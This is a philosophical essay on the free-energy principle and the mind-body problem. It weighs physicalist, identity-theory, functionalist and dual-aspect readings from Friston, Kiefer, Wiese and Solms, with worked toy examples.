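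Whether averages are the right level depends on facts about brains that cannot be derived from the mathematics. If the cells that trigger squinting received signals only from the fourth neuron, they would respond differently to a rate of 40 and a rate of 25, even though the average was the same. The belief would then be a poor guide to the person's behaviour.

Friston and colleagues offer this reading as a foundation for physicalist theories of consciousness, not as a theory of consciousness itself. One such theory is computational functionalism, which defines mental states by their roles in computation. In a footnote they grant that functionalism is neutral about what mental states are made of, so their physicalism must have another source.

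### Three classes of system

Although the differences are gradual, Friston and colleagues distinguish three classes:

- systems that only behave "as if" they computed with probabilistic beliefs
- systems that are easier to explain if one treats them as computing
- systems that one can usefully describe as representing things, as well as computing

The line between "as if" systems and computing systems depends on an account of computation, which the paper does not give. To say that a computing system also represents, we must ascribe content to its internal states by saying what they are about. Friston and colleagues allow for computation without representation. For example, a machine that turns ABC into CBA computes something whether or not the letters stand for anything. They think these classes of system could mark a break between life and consciousness, even if there is none between life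 and mind.

The usefulness of these classes depends on who is doing the explaining. A being that could follow every neuron in a person's head might have no use for talk of beliefs, but the person would still have them. A materialist who wants beliefs to be real must therefore treat usefulness as a sign of something in the system itself. The average firing rate is a reasonable candidate, because it affects what happens next whether or not anyone calculates it. Beni and Friston (2024) similarly write in *Carving teleology at its joints* that even if one adopts Dennett's intentional stance, not all the patterns it reveals deserve equal weight. They propose to distinguish these patterns by temporal depth, which is how far ahead a system's generative model reaches.

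### Looking ahead

The 2020 paper measures temporal depth with the intrinsic information geometry, in which distance levels off as a system settles into its steady state. Friston and colleagues call the time this takes the critical time. If a system has a short critical time, its state soon stops depending on where it started. Their example is the gill-withdrawal reflex of the sea slug *Aplysia*. People have a long critical time and look as if they are pursuing long-term plans.

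For a creature that will have settled by the critical time, they relate the probability of a course of action to its expected free energy:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence between the external states the creature predicts if it takes the action and the states characteristic of it. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its sensations would be even if it knew the external state. Suppose someone can consult either a clear road sign or one so fogged that two place names would look equally likely, whichever was painted on it. The clear sign has an ambiguity of zero and the fogged one about 0.69 nats. If the risks are equal, the person should look at the clear sign.

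Friston and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simulations. In one, a simulated arm produces something like handwriting. Its internal states run through a repeating sequence of locations that attract the finger, and reflexes move the joints to match the predicted sensations. The arm does not compare one course of action with another. In the other, a simulated agent looks at a picture of a face that may be upright, inverted or rotated, and these possibilities are built into its model. Before each eye movement, it calculates where looking would best reduce its uncertainty. Over eight eye movements, it assigns a higher probability to the right answer, and it tends not to return to places it has just inspected. Friston and colleagues suggest that the second kind of simulation may better account for intentional behaviour.

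Critical time alone is a poor measure of foresight. If the row of beads starts out of place, the slowest part of its displacement shrinks to a twentieth in about five units of time. In a fluid a thousand times thicker, this would take about five thousand units, so the starting positions would affect the beads for much longer, but the beads would have no more foresight. Friston and colleagues suggest a test that may be better, which is whether a model covers a single future or several possible futures that depend on what the system does. The beads fail this test at any fluid thickness.

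Beni and Friston develop the second test. One can describe the weather and natural selection as minimising free energy, but neither has a model of what would happen if it acted differently. They also argue that having several layers is not enough, because a single cell may have layers without the kind of agency that planning involves. In the interview with Friston and Sobrado, Friston adds that a system's internal workings must be partly disconnected from its actions, so that one can describe the system as inferring what it is doing. He expects this requirement to rule out human-like subjective experience in thermostats, viruses and small insects.

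A system with temporal depth still belongs to the "as if" class. Beni and Friston write that such systems "(appear to) engage in planning", and the 2020 paper likewise says that they look as if they select actions by expected free energy. A deep model allows a richer description of the system but leaves open whether that description is literally true.

In a report published by the journal, an anonymous referee of the paper by Friston and colleagues objected to the line they draw between conscious and unconscious systems. The referee wrote that the formalism gives an extrinsic geometry to almost everything, so requiring complexity is an extra, ad hoc postulate. In the referee's view, their starting point leads more directly to the conclusion that very simple systems have very simple experiences. In the published paper, Friston and colleagues note that their categories do not imply a "phase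 transition" between unconscious and conscious systems, but they keep the further conditions. Physicalists may add such conditions, since they don't hold that every physical thing has a mind. But the evidence for the conditions would have to come from psychology and neuroscience, because the free-energy principle applies equally to systems that don't meet them.

Sánchez-Cañizares raises a different worry, that talk of future outcomes influencing present choices is hard to reconcile with a physicalism in which causes precede their effects. This worry is easy to answer, because the predictions that guide a choice are encoded in the system's present states, which can have their effects even if the predicted outcome never occurs.

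### Why should matter come first?

The referee who objected to the complexity requirement also asked Friston and colleagues why the physical should "take precedence" if each geometry can be reduced to the other. Both geometries compare probability distributions, and a distribution of a system's own states is no more material than a distribution of external states.

The necessary link that Friston and colleagues call reducibility holds equally in both directions. For example, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but this gives no reason to think its sides are more basic than its angles. A link of this kind between mind and matter would give some support to monism, but it would support neutral monism as much as physicalism.

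Even the word "reducible" is too strong, because neither geometry can be calculated from the other alone. Two changes to the row of beads show this. If someone removes the left-hand bead and its two springs, and joins the middle bead to the wall with a single spring half as stiff, the right-hand bead's displacements keep the same distribution, but there is no longer a left-hand bead for it to encode beliefs about. If someone instead keeps all three beads and ties the middle one to its resting place with a fifth spring, the right-hand bead encodes the same beliefs, but its variance falls from 3/4 to 5/8. The table gives the distance in each geometry when the right-hand bead goes from 2 to 0.

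| | Intrinsic distance | Extrinsic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 2.31 | 2.83 |
| Left-hand bead replaced by a spring | 2.31 | None |
| Middle bead tied down | 2.53 | 2.83 |

Within any one row, the whole arrangement of beads, springs and warm fluid, including the part outside the blanket, fixes the link between the geometries. This is a better starting point for physicalism than mutual reducibility, because both geometries depend on the physical arrangement and not on each other.

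The earlier point about neural detail also supports the one-way dependence that physicalists need, in which the physical fixes the mental but not the reverse. The four firing rates determine their average, but different sets of rates can give the same average. If beliefs correspond to averages, then beliefs depend on the neurons in this one-way sense. Friston and colleagues cannot also hold that the two are equally reducible to each other, and the one-way dependence is the more useful claim for them. *The Awareness-First Theory*, a 2026 paper that treats Markovian monism as neutral, compares moving between the two descriptions to a change of coordinates. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the argument from averages, because taking an average loses information and a change of coordinates does not.

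A neutral monist can reply that this is a difference between fine and coarse descriptions, not between matter and mind. The temperature of a gas also leaves out detail, but it isn't mental. The finest description might be of something neither physical nor mental, and the Langevin equation doesn't rule this out. The result is physicalist because Friston and colleagues assume that the internal states are physical, such as the activity of neurons. That assumption is reasonable, but its support comes from how much physics and biology already explain about neurons, not from the equation.

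Friston and colleagues also say that physical and computational properties are not identical. In a footnote, they use this distinction to interpret an earlier remark by Hobson and Friston, who called themselves dualists only in the sense that "while the brain is material, the mind is immaterial". The remark may be compatible with physicalism, because computational properties could depend on physical ones without being identical to them. For example, being a winning lottery ticket is not identical to any property of the paper, but the ticket, the draw and the rules together determine which ticket wins. A physicalist who holds this view still has to explain how computational properties make any difference to what happens.

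### Structural realism

In their conclusion, Friston and colleagues suggest that structural realism is perhaps the most tenable way to treat the two geometries. Structural realists hold that we can learn from science how things are related, but are more cautious about what those things are in themselves. A structural realist can say that any movement of the average internal state comes with a movement in the space of beliefs, without saying what beliefs ultimately are. Friston and colleagues welcome this because it "takes the pressure off" strong claims about what exists. They add that anyone who wants to go further would have to argue much more carefully.

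Reductive materialism claims more than structural realism does. A structural realist could accept every equation in the paper and remain undecided between physicalism and neutral monism. Some structural realists hold that only structure exists, but this view does not give priority to matter either. Appealing to structural realism therefore helps defend the claim that the two descriptions are lawfully connected, but it does not strengthen the case for physicalism.

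Their description of the connection is even less favourable to physicalism. They say that statistical physics and belief updating both supervene on the same space of average internal states, so neither can differ without a difference in that space. Unless one already regards this shared base as physical, the view resembles the neutral monism that they reject. *A critical analysis of Markovian monism* makes the broader objection that one cannot simply transfer a model's properties to the system it models, whether one regards the model as a material thing, a fiction or a mathematical structure.

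### Identity and causation

Friston took a firmer position in the June 2026 interview with him and Sobrado. He agreed that his account of subjective experience was a functionalist one with more mathematical detail, but added that the free-energy principle itself neither implies nor rules out functionalism. When pressed to choose, he identified experience with the brain's physical activity.

Functionalism and identity theory usually conflict, because functionalism allows systems made of very different materials to have the same kind of experience. Friston can hold both if he means that each particular experience is a particular physical activity, and that the activity's role makes it an experience. Another physical system could then have the same kind of experience if its activity filled the same role. This claim is weaker than Kiefer's proposal that mental states are particular forms of physical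 energy.

Identifying mental states with physical states would solve the property dualists' problem of explaining how feelings cause movement. If a person's thirst is a certain pattern of brain activity, and that activity moves the person's hand towards a glass, then the thirst moves the hand. Because the felt state and the physical state are the same state, they are not competing causes of the movement.

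Friston's strict view of causation complicates even this. If, as he told Sobrado, only the present state of the whole universe causes what happens next, then neither the thirst nor any single neuron is the true cause of the movement. Nor is a stone the true cause of a window breaking, so mental causes have the same standing as ordinary physical ones. The view also seems to conflict with the 2020 paper, which placed causation at the level of large-scale states.

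The two can be reconciled when the large-scale states follow a law of their own. In the row of beads, the sum of the end beads' displacements and the position of the middle bead form such a pair. Call the sum S and the middle bead's position b. Then

dS/dτ = 2b − 2S + ω₁

db/dτ = S − 2b + ω₂

where ω₁ and ω₂ are random kicks. Anyone who knows S and b can predict their future as well as someone who also knows where each end bead is. If the averages that encode beliefs also predict their own future in this way, talk of beliefs as causes has the same form as Friston's talk of physical causes. Whether they do has to be found out separately for each part of the brain, and the free-energy principle doesn't guarantee it.

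Sánchez-Cañizares doubts that the physicalist reading leaves beliefs any causal role. He argues that beliefs about the outside "need not have causal power", because one can explain the internal dynamics without mentioning them. Under such readings, he places intentionality and computation in the "epiphenomenal realm", meaning that they would be by-products with no effects. An identity theorist can reply that if the belief is the activity that the explanation describes, the explanation includes the belief even without using the word.

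This reply accounts for the activity but perhaps not for what the belief is about. The philosopher Fred Dretske described a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the same sounds would have broken the glass even if they had meant nothing. Similarly, the right-hand bead would move in the same way if a concealed machine, rather than the left-hand bead, were moving the middle one. The right-hand bead's belief is about the left-hand bead only because of how the two are connected, and that connection makes no further difference once the middle bead's movements are fixed.

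Friston could say that the content of a belief helps to explain whether an action achieves its aim, while the physical activity explains how the hand moves. A person with a correct belief about where a glass is will usually grasp it, but with the same brain activity, they will usually miss if someone has moved the glass.

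## Are mental states physical energy states, or patterns of computation?

A physicalist who accepts the free-energy principle still has to say which physical facts are identical to mental facts. Kiefer proposes that they are facts about energy. On his view, a brain revises its beliefs by lowering its own thermodynamic free energy, and the mental and physical descriptions refer to the same quantity. Wiese and Friston appeal to computation instead, but add a condition on the kind of physical system that performs it.

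### One formula in physics and in statistics

Converting nats to joules leaves the two free energies distinct, and Kiefer wants more than a conversion. On the physical side he uses the Helmholtz free energy, the most work that a system can do at a constant temperature and volume:

A = U − TS

Here U is the system's average energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. TS is the part of the energy that is disordered motion and so cannot do work.

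Variational free energy has the same form if the "energy" of a possible cause is the negative logarithm of its joint probability with the evidence. Suppose someone sees a wet pavement, and their generative model assigns a probability of 0.3 to rain with a wet pavement and 0.1 to a wet pavement without rain. Rain then has an energy of 1.20 nats, and no rain has an energy of 2.30 nats. Free energy is lowest when the person believes the probability of rain is 3/4, which is also what Bayes's rule gives (0.3 divided by 0.4).

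| Probability given to rain | Average energy | Entropy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| 3/4 | 1.48 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The same table could describe a microscopic switch that has an energy of 1.20 kT when it is on and 2.30 kT when it is off. In warm surroundings the switch flips back and forth. Lower-energy states are more probable, so it settles into being on three-quarters of the time, with a Helmholtz free energy of 0.92 kT. If "on" represents rain, the switch comes to represent the correct belief by reaching its lowest free energy. Kiefer argues that networks of neurons do something similar on a large scale.

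A brain cannot follow this process to the end, since an organism with no thermodynamic free energy left would be dead. Kiefer replies that a brain's free energy also falls as it settles back into its steady state after new input disturbs it, even though food keeps it from reaching equilibrium. Learning does not require the lowest possible free energy either. Contrastive divergence, a method for training artificial networks, uses only the first few steps of the descent toward that minimum.

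### A code that makes the two match

The usual account of predictive coding in the brain conflicts with this identity. In Friston's version, neural activity encodes the mean and variance of a belief, so variational free energy has a definite value for each momentary state of the brain. Helmholtz free energy has no value for a single momentary state, because it depends on all the states a system might be in and how probable they are. For example, when the middle bead is at 2, a right-hand bead at 0 has a variational free energy of 3.92 nats, but the entropy in the Helmholtz formula is a property of the bead's whole distribution of positions. Helmholtz free energy also involves only one distribution, whereas variational free energy compares a belief with a generative model.

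Kiefer's solution is a stochastic code, in which the probability that a unit fires equals the probability of what it represents. A neuron that represents rain would be active three-quarters of the time when the probability of rain is 3/4. Several early artificial neural networks are suited to such a code. The code removes one of the differences between the two free energies, because it makes the entropy of the belief equal to the entropy of the physical states that encode it.

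To fit the belief and the model into one distribution, Kiefer borrows the wake-sleep algorithm, another method for training artificial networks. In the wake phase, sensory input drives the units, and their firing expresses the belief, Q. In the sleep phase, the network's own model drives them, and their firing expresses what the model expects, P. If the phases are equally common, the overall probability that a unit fires is

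R = ½Q + ½P

Once learning has made Q and P equal, R equals both. The firing probabilities then follow the same law as the switch, and Kiefer concludes that the two free energies are equal. Before that point, he argues only that they should rise and fall together, because a unit behaves less predictably when the two phases drive it in different directions. If a unit has a 90 per cent probability of firing in the wake phase and 10 per cent in the sleep phase, R is 50 per cent and its entropy is 0.69 nats. If training then raises the sleep-phase probability to 90 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

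This part of the argument is weak. If both phases had given 50 per cent, they would have agreed completely, but the entropy would still have been 0.69. Entropy is also subtracted in the Helmholtz formula, so a fall in entropy by itself raises the Helmholtz free energy, in this case by more than a third of kT. For both free energies to fall, the unit's average energy must fall by more than this increase, which the code does not guarantee.

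Kiefer treats the wake-sleep model as a first approximation. Its alternating phases have no biological motivation, and it does not exactly minimise free energy. He suggests that a form of predictive coding would do better if it encoded variances stochastically.

The row of beads happens to have a stochastic code. While someone holds the middle bead at 2, the positions of the two end beads have the same mean and variance. The proportion of time that the right-hand bead spends in any region therefore equals the probability that the left-hand bead is in the corresponding region. If the right-hand beads in many such rows start with an average position of 0 and the same variance, the Helmholtz free energy of each falls by exactly kT as they settle, which matches the fall of 1 nat in variational free energy. If the two left-hand springs were twice as stiff, the match would fail, because the left-hand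 bead's variance would be 1/4 and the right-hand bead's would still be 1/2.

So a stochastic code is a strict condition, but springs can meet it. Kiefer accepts that his thesis covers any system whose internal dynamics encode a generative model in this way. If such inference is enough for a mind, he says, the result is close to panpsychism. He doubts that reserving "mind" for systems with complex models offers more than "verbal comfort", since a protozoan's beliefs and a person's would both be probability distributions over external states.

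### From equal quantities to identity

Even a perfect numerical match would not establish identity. For example, the height of the liquid in a thermometer encodes the temperature without being the temperature. Kiefer acknowledges that his arguments support only a mathematical equality, and he draws on two philosophers to get from equality to identity.

In the 1950s J. J. C. Smart argued that if mental states and brain states correlate closely, the simplest hypothesis is that they are the same states, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. David Lewis gave the argument a stricter form in 1972. He began with everyday truisms about the mind, such as truisms about what tends to cause a sensation and what it leads people to do. Together these truisms define each mental state by its place in a network of causes and effects. If neuroscientists find brain states that occupy those places,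 it follows logically that the mental states are those brain states. Similarly, if "the thief" means whoever took the key and opened the safe, and the evidence shows that the gardener did both, then the gardener is the thief, and no further law is needed to connect the two.

Kiefer replaces Lewis's truisms with the equations of variational inference, which specify how hypotheses and their probabilities change. Physical energy dynamics then fill the roles that the equations define.

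Lewis's argument requires exactly one set of states to fill the roles. But several sets of beliefs may fit the same motion, as they do in the row of four beads. A stochastic code reduces this freedom by fixing which probability each unit expresses, but leaves open what the unit represents. A switch in a laboratory drawer could have energies of 1.20 and 2.30 kT and no connection with the weather. It would have the same Helmholtz free energy as the switch that represents rain, but no belief about rain. The argument can therefore identify a belief, at most, with an energy state that is connected to the world in the right way.

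The equations also leave out experiences such as pain and the look of red, which Lewis's truisms included. They describe only how probabilities are revised. The identity extends to these experiences only if their roles also consist in belief updating.

Kiefer compares his thesis to the identification of inertial and gravitational mass. Inertial mass is an object's resistance to acceleration, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Physicists established by experiment that the two masses are equal long before anyone could explain why. The comparison shows that two different concepts can apply to one quantity, but it also sets a high standard of evidence. Kiefer describes conditions under which it would be plausible to identify the two free energies, but he offers no proof that they are identical and no measurements of them.

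Kiefer claims that his identity thesis is testable. Even if no experiment could refute the free-energy principle by itself, the principle and the thesis together predict a stochastic code in the brain. Irregular firing alone would not confirm this prediction. If a belief corresponds to the average activity of many neurons, as Friston and colleagues assume, irregular firing is noise that averaging removes. In Kiefer's code the irregularity carries information, so it should change with uncertainty. For example, as the evidence for rain weakened from near certainty to an even chance, the cells that represent rain should become less predictable by a specific amount. The absence of this change would count against the thesis, but a property dualist could accept its presence as a fact about how brains store probabilities.

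### Are there really two free energies?

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, argue that the shared formula conceals two different ideas. One is a trade-off between a constraint and uncertainty. Suppose we know only that many throws of a die averaged 2. The least biased distribution with that average is the one with the greatest entropy. About 48 per cent of its throws are ones, and each higher number is roughly half as common as the one before, down to about 2 per cent for sixes. Finding this distribution means minimising a free energy in which the number of dots takes the place of energy. Helmholtz free energy is the special case in which the constraint concerns physical energy.

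Variational free energy, by contrast, measures error. It compares a trial distribution with a reference function and is lowest when the two have the same shape. Gottwald and Braun point out that many other measures would have the same lowest point. Defining an energy as the negative logarithm of the reference function turns one kind of free energy into the other, but it doesn't explain why such an energy should exist in the system or why the two should correspond. Gottwald and Braun call the two kinds of free energy "inherently distinct".

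Kiefer could answer that a difference in definition and purpose does not rule out identity, since inertial and gravitational mass also differ in that way. This is a fair reply to the word "distinct", but it does not address the objection that the energies are invented. Every belief about rain has "energies" of 1.20 and 2.30 nats if we choose to write its probabilities that way. The identity thesis requires the neurons to have corresponding energies in joules that someone could measure without knowing anything about the belief. The formula alone gives no reason to expect that they do.

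The physical evidence shows that variational and thermodynamic free energy are connected, but not that they are equal. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, cite a 2013 result by Biswa Sengupta, Martin Stemmler and Friston that a system which predicts its input well also uses less energy to compute. When predictions are accurate, incoming data cause fewer of the state changes that use energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

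Real systems usually use more than the minimum energy. Fields and colleagues report that molecular switches powered by ATP, the cell's main fuel, typically use about ten times the minimum. Two cells could therefore use very different amounts of energy to perform the same inference. The ratio between the energy and the information crossing a boundary is fixed only at maximum efficiency.

Eating poses a more basic problem for Kiefer's thesis. Models based on the principle usually treat eating as an expected outcome, so a hungry animal lowers its variational free energy when it finds food. The meal also increases the animal's store of thermodynamic free energy, so the two quantities move in opposite directions. The thesis can therefore apply only to the energy involved in representation, not to the animal's whole supply.

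It is not obvious how to separate that energy from the rest. Organisms separate fuel from information to some extent, as the eyes and the gut show. Fields and colleagues explain that this helps because each measurement would disturb the surroundings more if every channel had to carry fuel as well as signals. But they also hold that whether a part counts as computing or as supporting infrastructure depends on the interests of whoever describes the system. An identity theorist needs a division that exists in the brain whether or not anyone describes it. These trade-offs do not refute Kiefer's thesis, but they restrict it to a part of the brain's energy that nobody can identify from the equations alone.

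### Neural and computational correlates

Researchers looking for the basis of consciousness usually start with correlations. David Chalmers defines a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, under suitable conditions, for corresponding states of consciousness. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed a well-known candidate, synchronised oscillations in the visual cortex at around 40 to 70 cycles per second. A computational correlate is a property of the computations that neural activity performs, and systems made of different materials could share it.

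Wiese and Friston think computational correlates have some advantages. A correlation between oscillations and seeing doesn't explain why these oscillations accompany experience, whereas a computation might at least explain the abilities that come with the experience, such as correcting errors or planning. Computational correlates may also help with unusual cases such as hemispherotomy, an operation in which surgeons largely disconnect one hemisphere from the rest of the brain while leaving its blood supply intact. The disconnected hemisphere can no longer express anything in behaviour, and the usual tests, which look for a response to stimulation, do not work.

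The free-energy principle also suggests where to look for neural and computational correlates of consciousness. Neural correlates concern how probable the brain's own states are, so they belong to the intrinsic information geometry, while computational correlates concern the beliefs those states encode and belong to the extrinsic geometry. Wiese and Friston therefore reclassify a popular measure of consciousness, the compressibility of brain recordings, as a neural correlate, because it describes brain activity rather than what the activity encodes. Recordings are generally harder to compress when people are conscious, which indicates more complex activity. A computational measure might instead add up how far the encoded beliefs move in the extrinsic geometry.

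The finding about complexity seems to conflict with the principle, since a system that minimises free energy keeps the complexity of its beliefs down. Wiese and Friston reply that the system minimises complexity minus accuracy. In a complicated world, only complicated beliefs are accurate, so complexity can remain high. A disconnected hemisphere would still have a model shaped by its earlier experience of such a world.

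Wiese and Friston treat computational correlates as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. To show why, they examine two principles from the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, who associates consciousness with representations that are strong, stable and distinctive, and with representations of other representations. For Cleeremans, a strong representation involves many processing units. Under the free-energy principle, average activity encodes beliefs, so any neural representation involves many units. A prediction error represents how well another representation fits, so it is a representation of a representation. Even single-celled organisms may therefore meet some of these conditions, but Wiese and Friston do not want to call them conscious for that reason.

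A necessary condition for consciousness can still help rule systems out, but only if some systems fail it. Wiese and Friston admit that minimising free energy is too trivial a condition to help, since on their account every persisting self-organising system does it. They hope to find more informative conditions by modelling abilities linked to consciousness, such as certain kinds of learning, and looking for a mechanism that the models share. Evidence that this mechanism is necessary would have to come from studies of those abilities.

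Their argument that the computations are not sufficient also has a gap. If a single cell satisfies Cleeremans's principles, then those principles are not enough for consciousness, but a longer list might be. To rule that out, they need a system that performs all the right computations and still lacks consciousness. They think a simulation could be one.

### Being a conscious system and simulating one

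A program can simulate the row of beads by storing three numbers in memory and updating them with the equations of motion. The number for the right-hand bead encodes the same beliefs as the real bead. But the real bead moves because a spring pulls it, while the number changes because a processor fetches it, does a calculation and writes the result back.

Wiese and Friston base their distinction on this difference. In the right kind of system, the internal, blanket and external states in the computational description are also those of the physical system. The real row meets this condition. The simulated row's boundary exists only within the program. If the program simulates a hurricane instead, the computer's physical boundary stays the same, or at least does not change to match.

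They also connect the distinction with survival. A digital assistant might answer every question sensibly, but it would continue to exist if it answered with nonsense, whereas living things need to get the world roughly right to survive. One could object that a company would soon switch off such an assistant. Its existence would then depend on its answers, but because its owners decide whether to keep it running, not because it maintains itself.

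Wiese and Friston consider the objection that their condition fails to separate simulations from real systems. A computer that simulates inference must have physical states that encode the beliefs. If one defines those states as internal, they will have their own Markov blanket, so the simulation seems to meet the condition. Wiese and Friston reply that a blanket depends on a system's dynamics, and that a computer's dynamics are very different from an organism's even when both encode the same beliefs.

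The reply succeeds only if the dynamics in question are those around the memory cells, specifically how the cells that represent inside, boundary and outside affect each other. Showing that the computer as a whole has a different boundary isn't enough, because Markov blankets can be nested, as they are in the brain.

This clearly distinguishes a brain from many simulations of it, but it doesn't show that the difference matters for consciousness. The real beads are the right kind of system and the simulated beads are not, yet neither row is conscious. Conscious organisms also differ from computers in being wet, but few functionalists would take that as evidence that consciousness depends on wetness. Someone who draws the line at causal structure still needs to argue that experience depends on it.

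### The difference from functionalism

One version of computational functionalism, which Chalmers calls the thesis of computational sufficiency, is that the right computational structure is enough for a mind. Wiese and Friston accept a modified version, in which the right computations are enough if the right kind of system performs them. They also allow that computation may not explain every aspect of consciousness.

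A machine made of any material could satisfy their condition if its parts affected each other in the right pattern. The view is therefore still close to functionalism, but the role that defines a mind includes physical causes as well as the steps of a calculation. Including physical causes also helps with an old objection that, if a computation is only a mapping from physical states to abstract ones, a rock might count as performing the same computation under a sufficiently ingenious mapping. The rock would fail a test that required the mapped states to have the right effects on one another and on the surroundings.

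Bishop and Nasuto think no repair of this kind can succeed. They argue that even when computation consists in real mechanisms, an observer still has to choose where the system ends and which differences between states count. They hold that consciousness depends on physical dynamics sustained by metabolism, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. Their objection has some force against the free-energy account, because a modeller chooses the variables before looking for a Markov blanket. But describing metabolism requires similar choices, such as which molecules belong to the cell.

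Kiefer is closer to functionalism than his talk of energy suggests. In Lewis's argument, the role determines which state is the mental one, and physics identifies what fills the role. A creature with a different chemistry could have the same belief if its energy states filled the same role. Kiefer also requires the encoded probabilities to appear in the physical behaviour of the parts, not only in a scheme for interpreting them.

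*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) compares consciousness with photosynthesis. A simulated leaf makes no glucose, because making glucose requires chemistry that the computer lacks. If consciousness also depends on particular molecules, a simulated brain would not be conscious, for the same reason. The comparison does not apply if consciousness depends on a more abstract organisation. The free-energy principle does not settle which is true, since its equations apply to molecules, neurons and whole animals.

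### Digital computers

Kiefer argues against minds in ordinary digital computers, as do Wiese and Friston. Kiefer's reason is that many digital formats use the same energy to store a probability of 0.1 as one of 0.9, whereas in real neural networks the energy increases with the probability. His identity thesis therefore excludes many neural networks simulated in software, but not analogue machines that work like neurons. Wiese and Friston think a desktop computer will probably never be conscious, whatever it computes.

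Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, asks which features of conscious organisms an artificial system would need. He rejects low energy use and close dependence on particular hardware as requirements. He also suspects that requiring a system to sustain its own existence partly through its computations is too strict. His best candidate is causal flow. In a standard computer, the stored values for inside, boundary and outside affect each other only through the processor. Machines that compute within their memory might allow more direct interaction.

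The main objection is that an intermediary may make no difference to whether a system is conscious. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify a relevant causal structure that it lacks. In their toy example, memory cells can have the same causal structure as a pair of interacting variables, because changing one cell has the same later effects as changing the corresponding variable. Their conclusion assumes that consciousness depends on this kind of causal organisation, and they do not claim that present computers are conscious.

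Wiese could reply that the processor is part of the causal organisation and so should count as a difference. But the beads also affect each other through springs, and most neurons do so through chemical signals. Whether one state affects another directly therefore depends on how finely the system is described, and Wiese needs a reason for choosing one level of description over another.

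## Does it support dual-aspect monism, neutral monism or panpsychism?

Physicalists who use the free-energy principle expect facts about the brain to explain facts about the mind. Solms thinks a single underlying process explains both, and that neither explains the other. In his view, the principle describes this process in terms that are neither mental nor physiological. Friston, who originated the principle, co-wrote a paper developing this view with Solms two years before he defended the physicalist view in a paper with Wiese and Hobson.

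### One process with two appearances

In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) start from two ways of observing an organism. The organism observes itself from the inside and finds a subject, while others observe it from the outside and find a body. Solms and Friston deny that either can be "explained away by the other". An explanation has to cover both sets of observations, so it must be more abstract than either.

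Their example is memory. A person who tries to keep a list of words in mind finds they can hold about seven, and physiologists can study the corresponding limit in how synapses behave. Miller's law, which says that short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two, covers both observations. Solms concludes that memory is a function and not a kind of stuff.

Solms and Friston propose that the function underlying consciousness is minimising free energy. In their account, the organism feels this as affect, meaning any pleasant or unpleasant feeling, such as hunger, fear or relief. An outside observer sees it as arousal spreading from the upper brainstem, part of the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord.

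Solms's comparison with lightning and thunder doesn't fit this view very well. An electrical discharge causes both the flash and the sound, but these are separate events, and the sound continues after the flash has ended. The comparison therefore suggests two effects of one cause, whereas a dual-aspect monist needs one thing that appears in two ways. The discharge and both its effects are also physical. Memory is a better example, although it leaves open what the function belongs to.

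### How uncertainty becomes feeling

A body stays alive by keeping certain quantities within bounds. Human core temperature, for example, has to remain between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. Much of this regulation, such as the control of blood pressure, happens without feeling. Solms thinks feeling becomes useful when an organism meets a situation for which it has no ready-made response. He therefore doesn't claim that thermostats are conscious, or even that all living things are.

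In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, Solms (2021) describes someone trying to escape from a room full of carbon dioxide. The person has never been there before and can't predict which way to turn, but the feeling of suffocation grows after a wrong turn and weakens after a right one. Solms thinks that, in general, moving away from a preferred state feels unpleasant and moving back towards it feels pleasant.

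The mathematical version uses precision, the weight that a system gives to a prediction error. For a single error e with precision w, and leaving out constants, Solms and Friston write free energy as

F = ½ (w e² − ln w)

A system can lower its free energy, F, by acting to change what it senses, by changing its prediction or by adjusting the precision, w. Solms and Friston identify consciousness with the adjustment of w. If the error, e, is steady, F is lowest when w equals 1/e². They take expected free energy to be −½ ln w, which rises as precision falls. The table applies these formulas to a person's body temperature, with a prediction of 37 degrees.

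| Core temperature | Error (e) | Best precision (w) | Expected free energy | Weighted error (w × e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.69 | 2 |
| 38 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 39 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Suppose the person's temperature rises from 37.5 to 39 degrees. Free energy is 7.31 nats if precision stays at 4, but 1.19 nats if precision is lowered to 0.25. Lowering precision therefore reduces present free energy, but it also raises expected free energy. Solms and Friston connect unpleasant feelings with that rise, so an organism can feel worse while its present free energy falls.

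Errors drive action in proportion to w × e, so the last column of the table implies that this person would respond only a quarter as strongly at 39 degrees as at 37.5, although survival requires a stronger response at 39. Solms and Friston present the formula as a simplification, and fuller models have many precisions. In his later summary, Solms says that things feel bad when confidence in the current prediction falls and confidence in the error signals rises. This describes an emergency better, but it requires two precisions that move in opposite directions, so the theory must also include an explanation of how they combine into one feeling.

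An organism also has several needs and can't act on all of them at once. Solms argues that it can't add them together either. If an animal's fear is five out of ten and its sleepiness is nine, treating the total as fourteen out of twenty might lead it to sleep when it should run. Its brain must therefore keep needs in separate categories, and he suggests that this is one reason thirst feels different from fear. The signals converge on the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, where the brain ranks the needs, taking current opportunities into account. The animal feels the need that ranks first and makes choices about it, while automatic routines deal with the others. For example, a frightened person may urinate without thinking about it.

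On this account, seeing and thinking become conscious only when brainstem arousal selects them because they are relevant to a felt need. Solms describes this as the change from "I feel like this" to "I feel like this about that".

The row of beads lacks what this theory requires, because the right-hand bead's belief has the same variance wherever the middle bead is. Its precision therefore never changes, and nothing in the row could rise and fall as felt uncertainty. Some ordinary devices do adjust precision. For example, a phone that works out its position from satellites can estimate how reliable each signal is and give less weight to the less reliable ones. If consciousness were just the adjustment of precision, the phone would have some consciousness.

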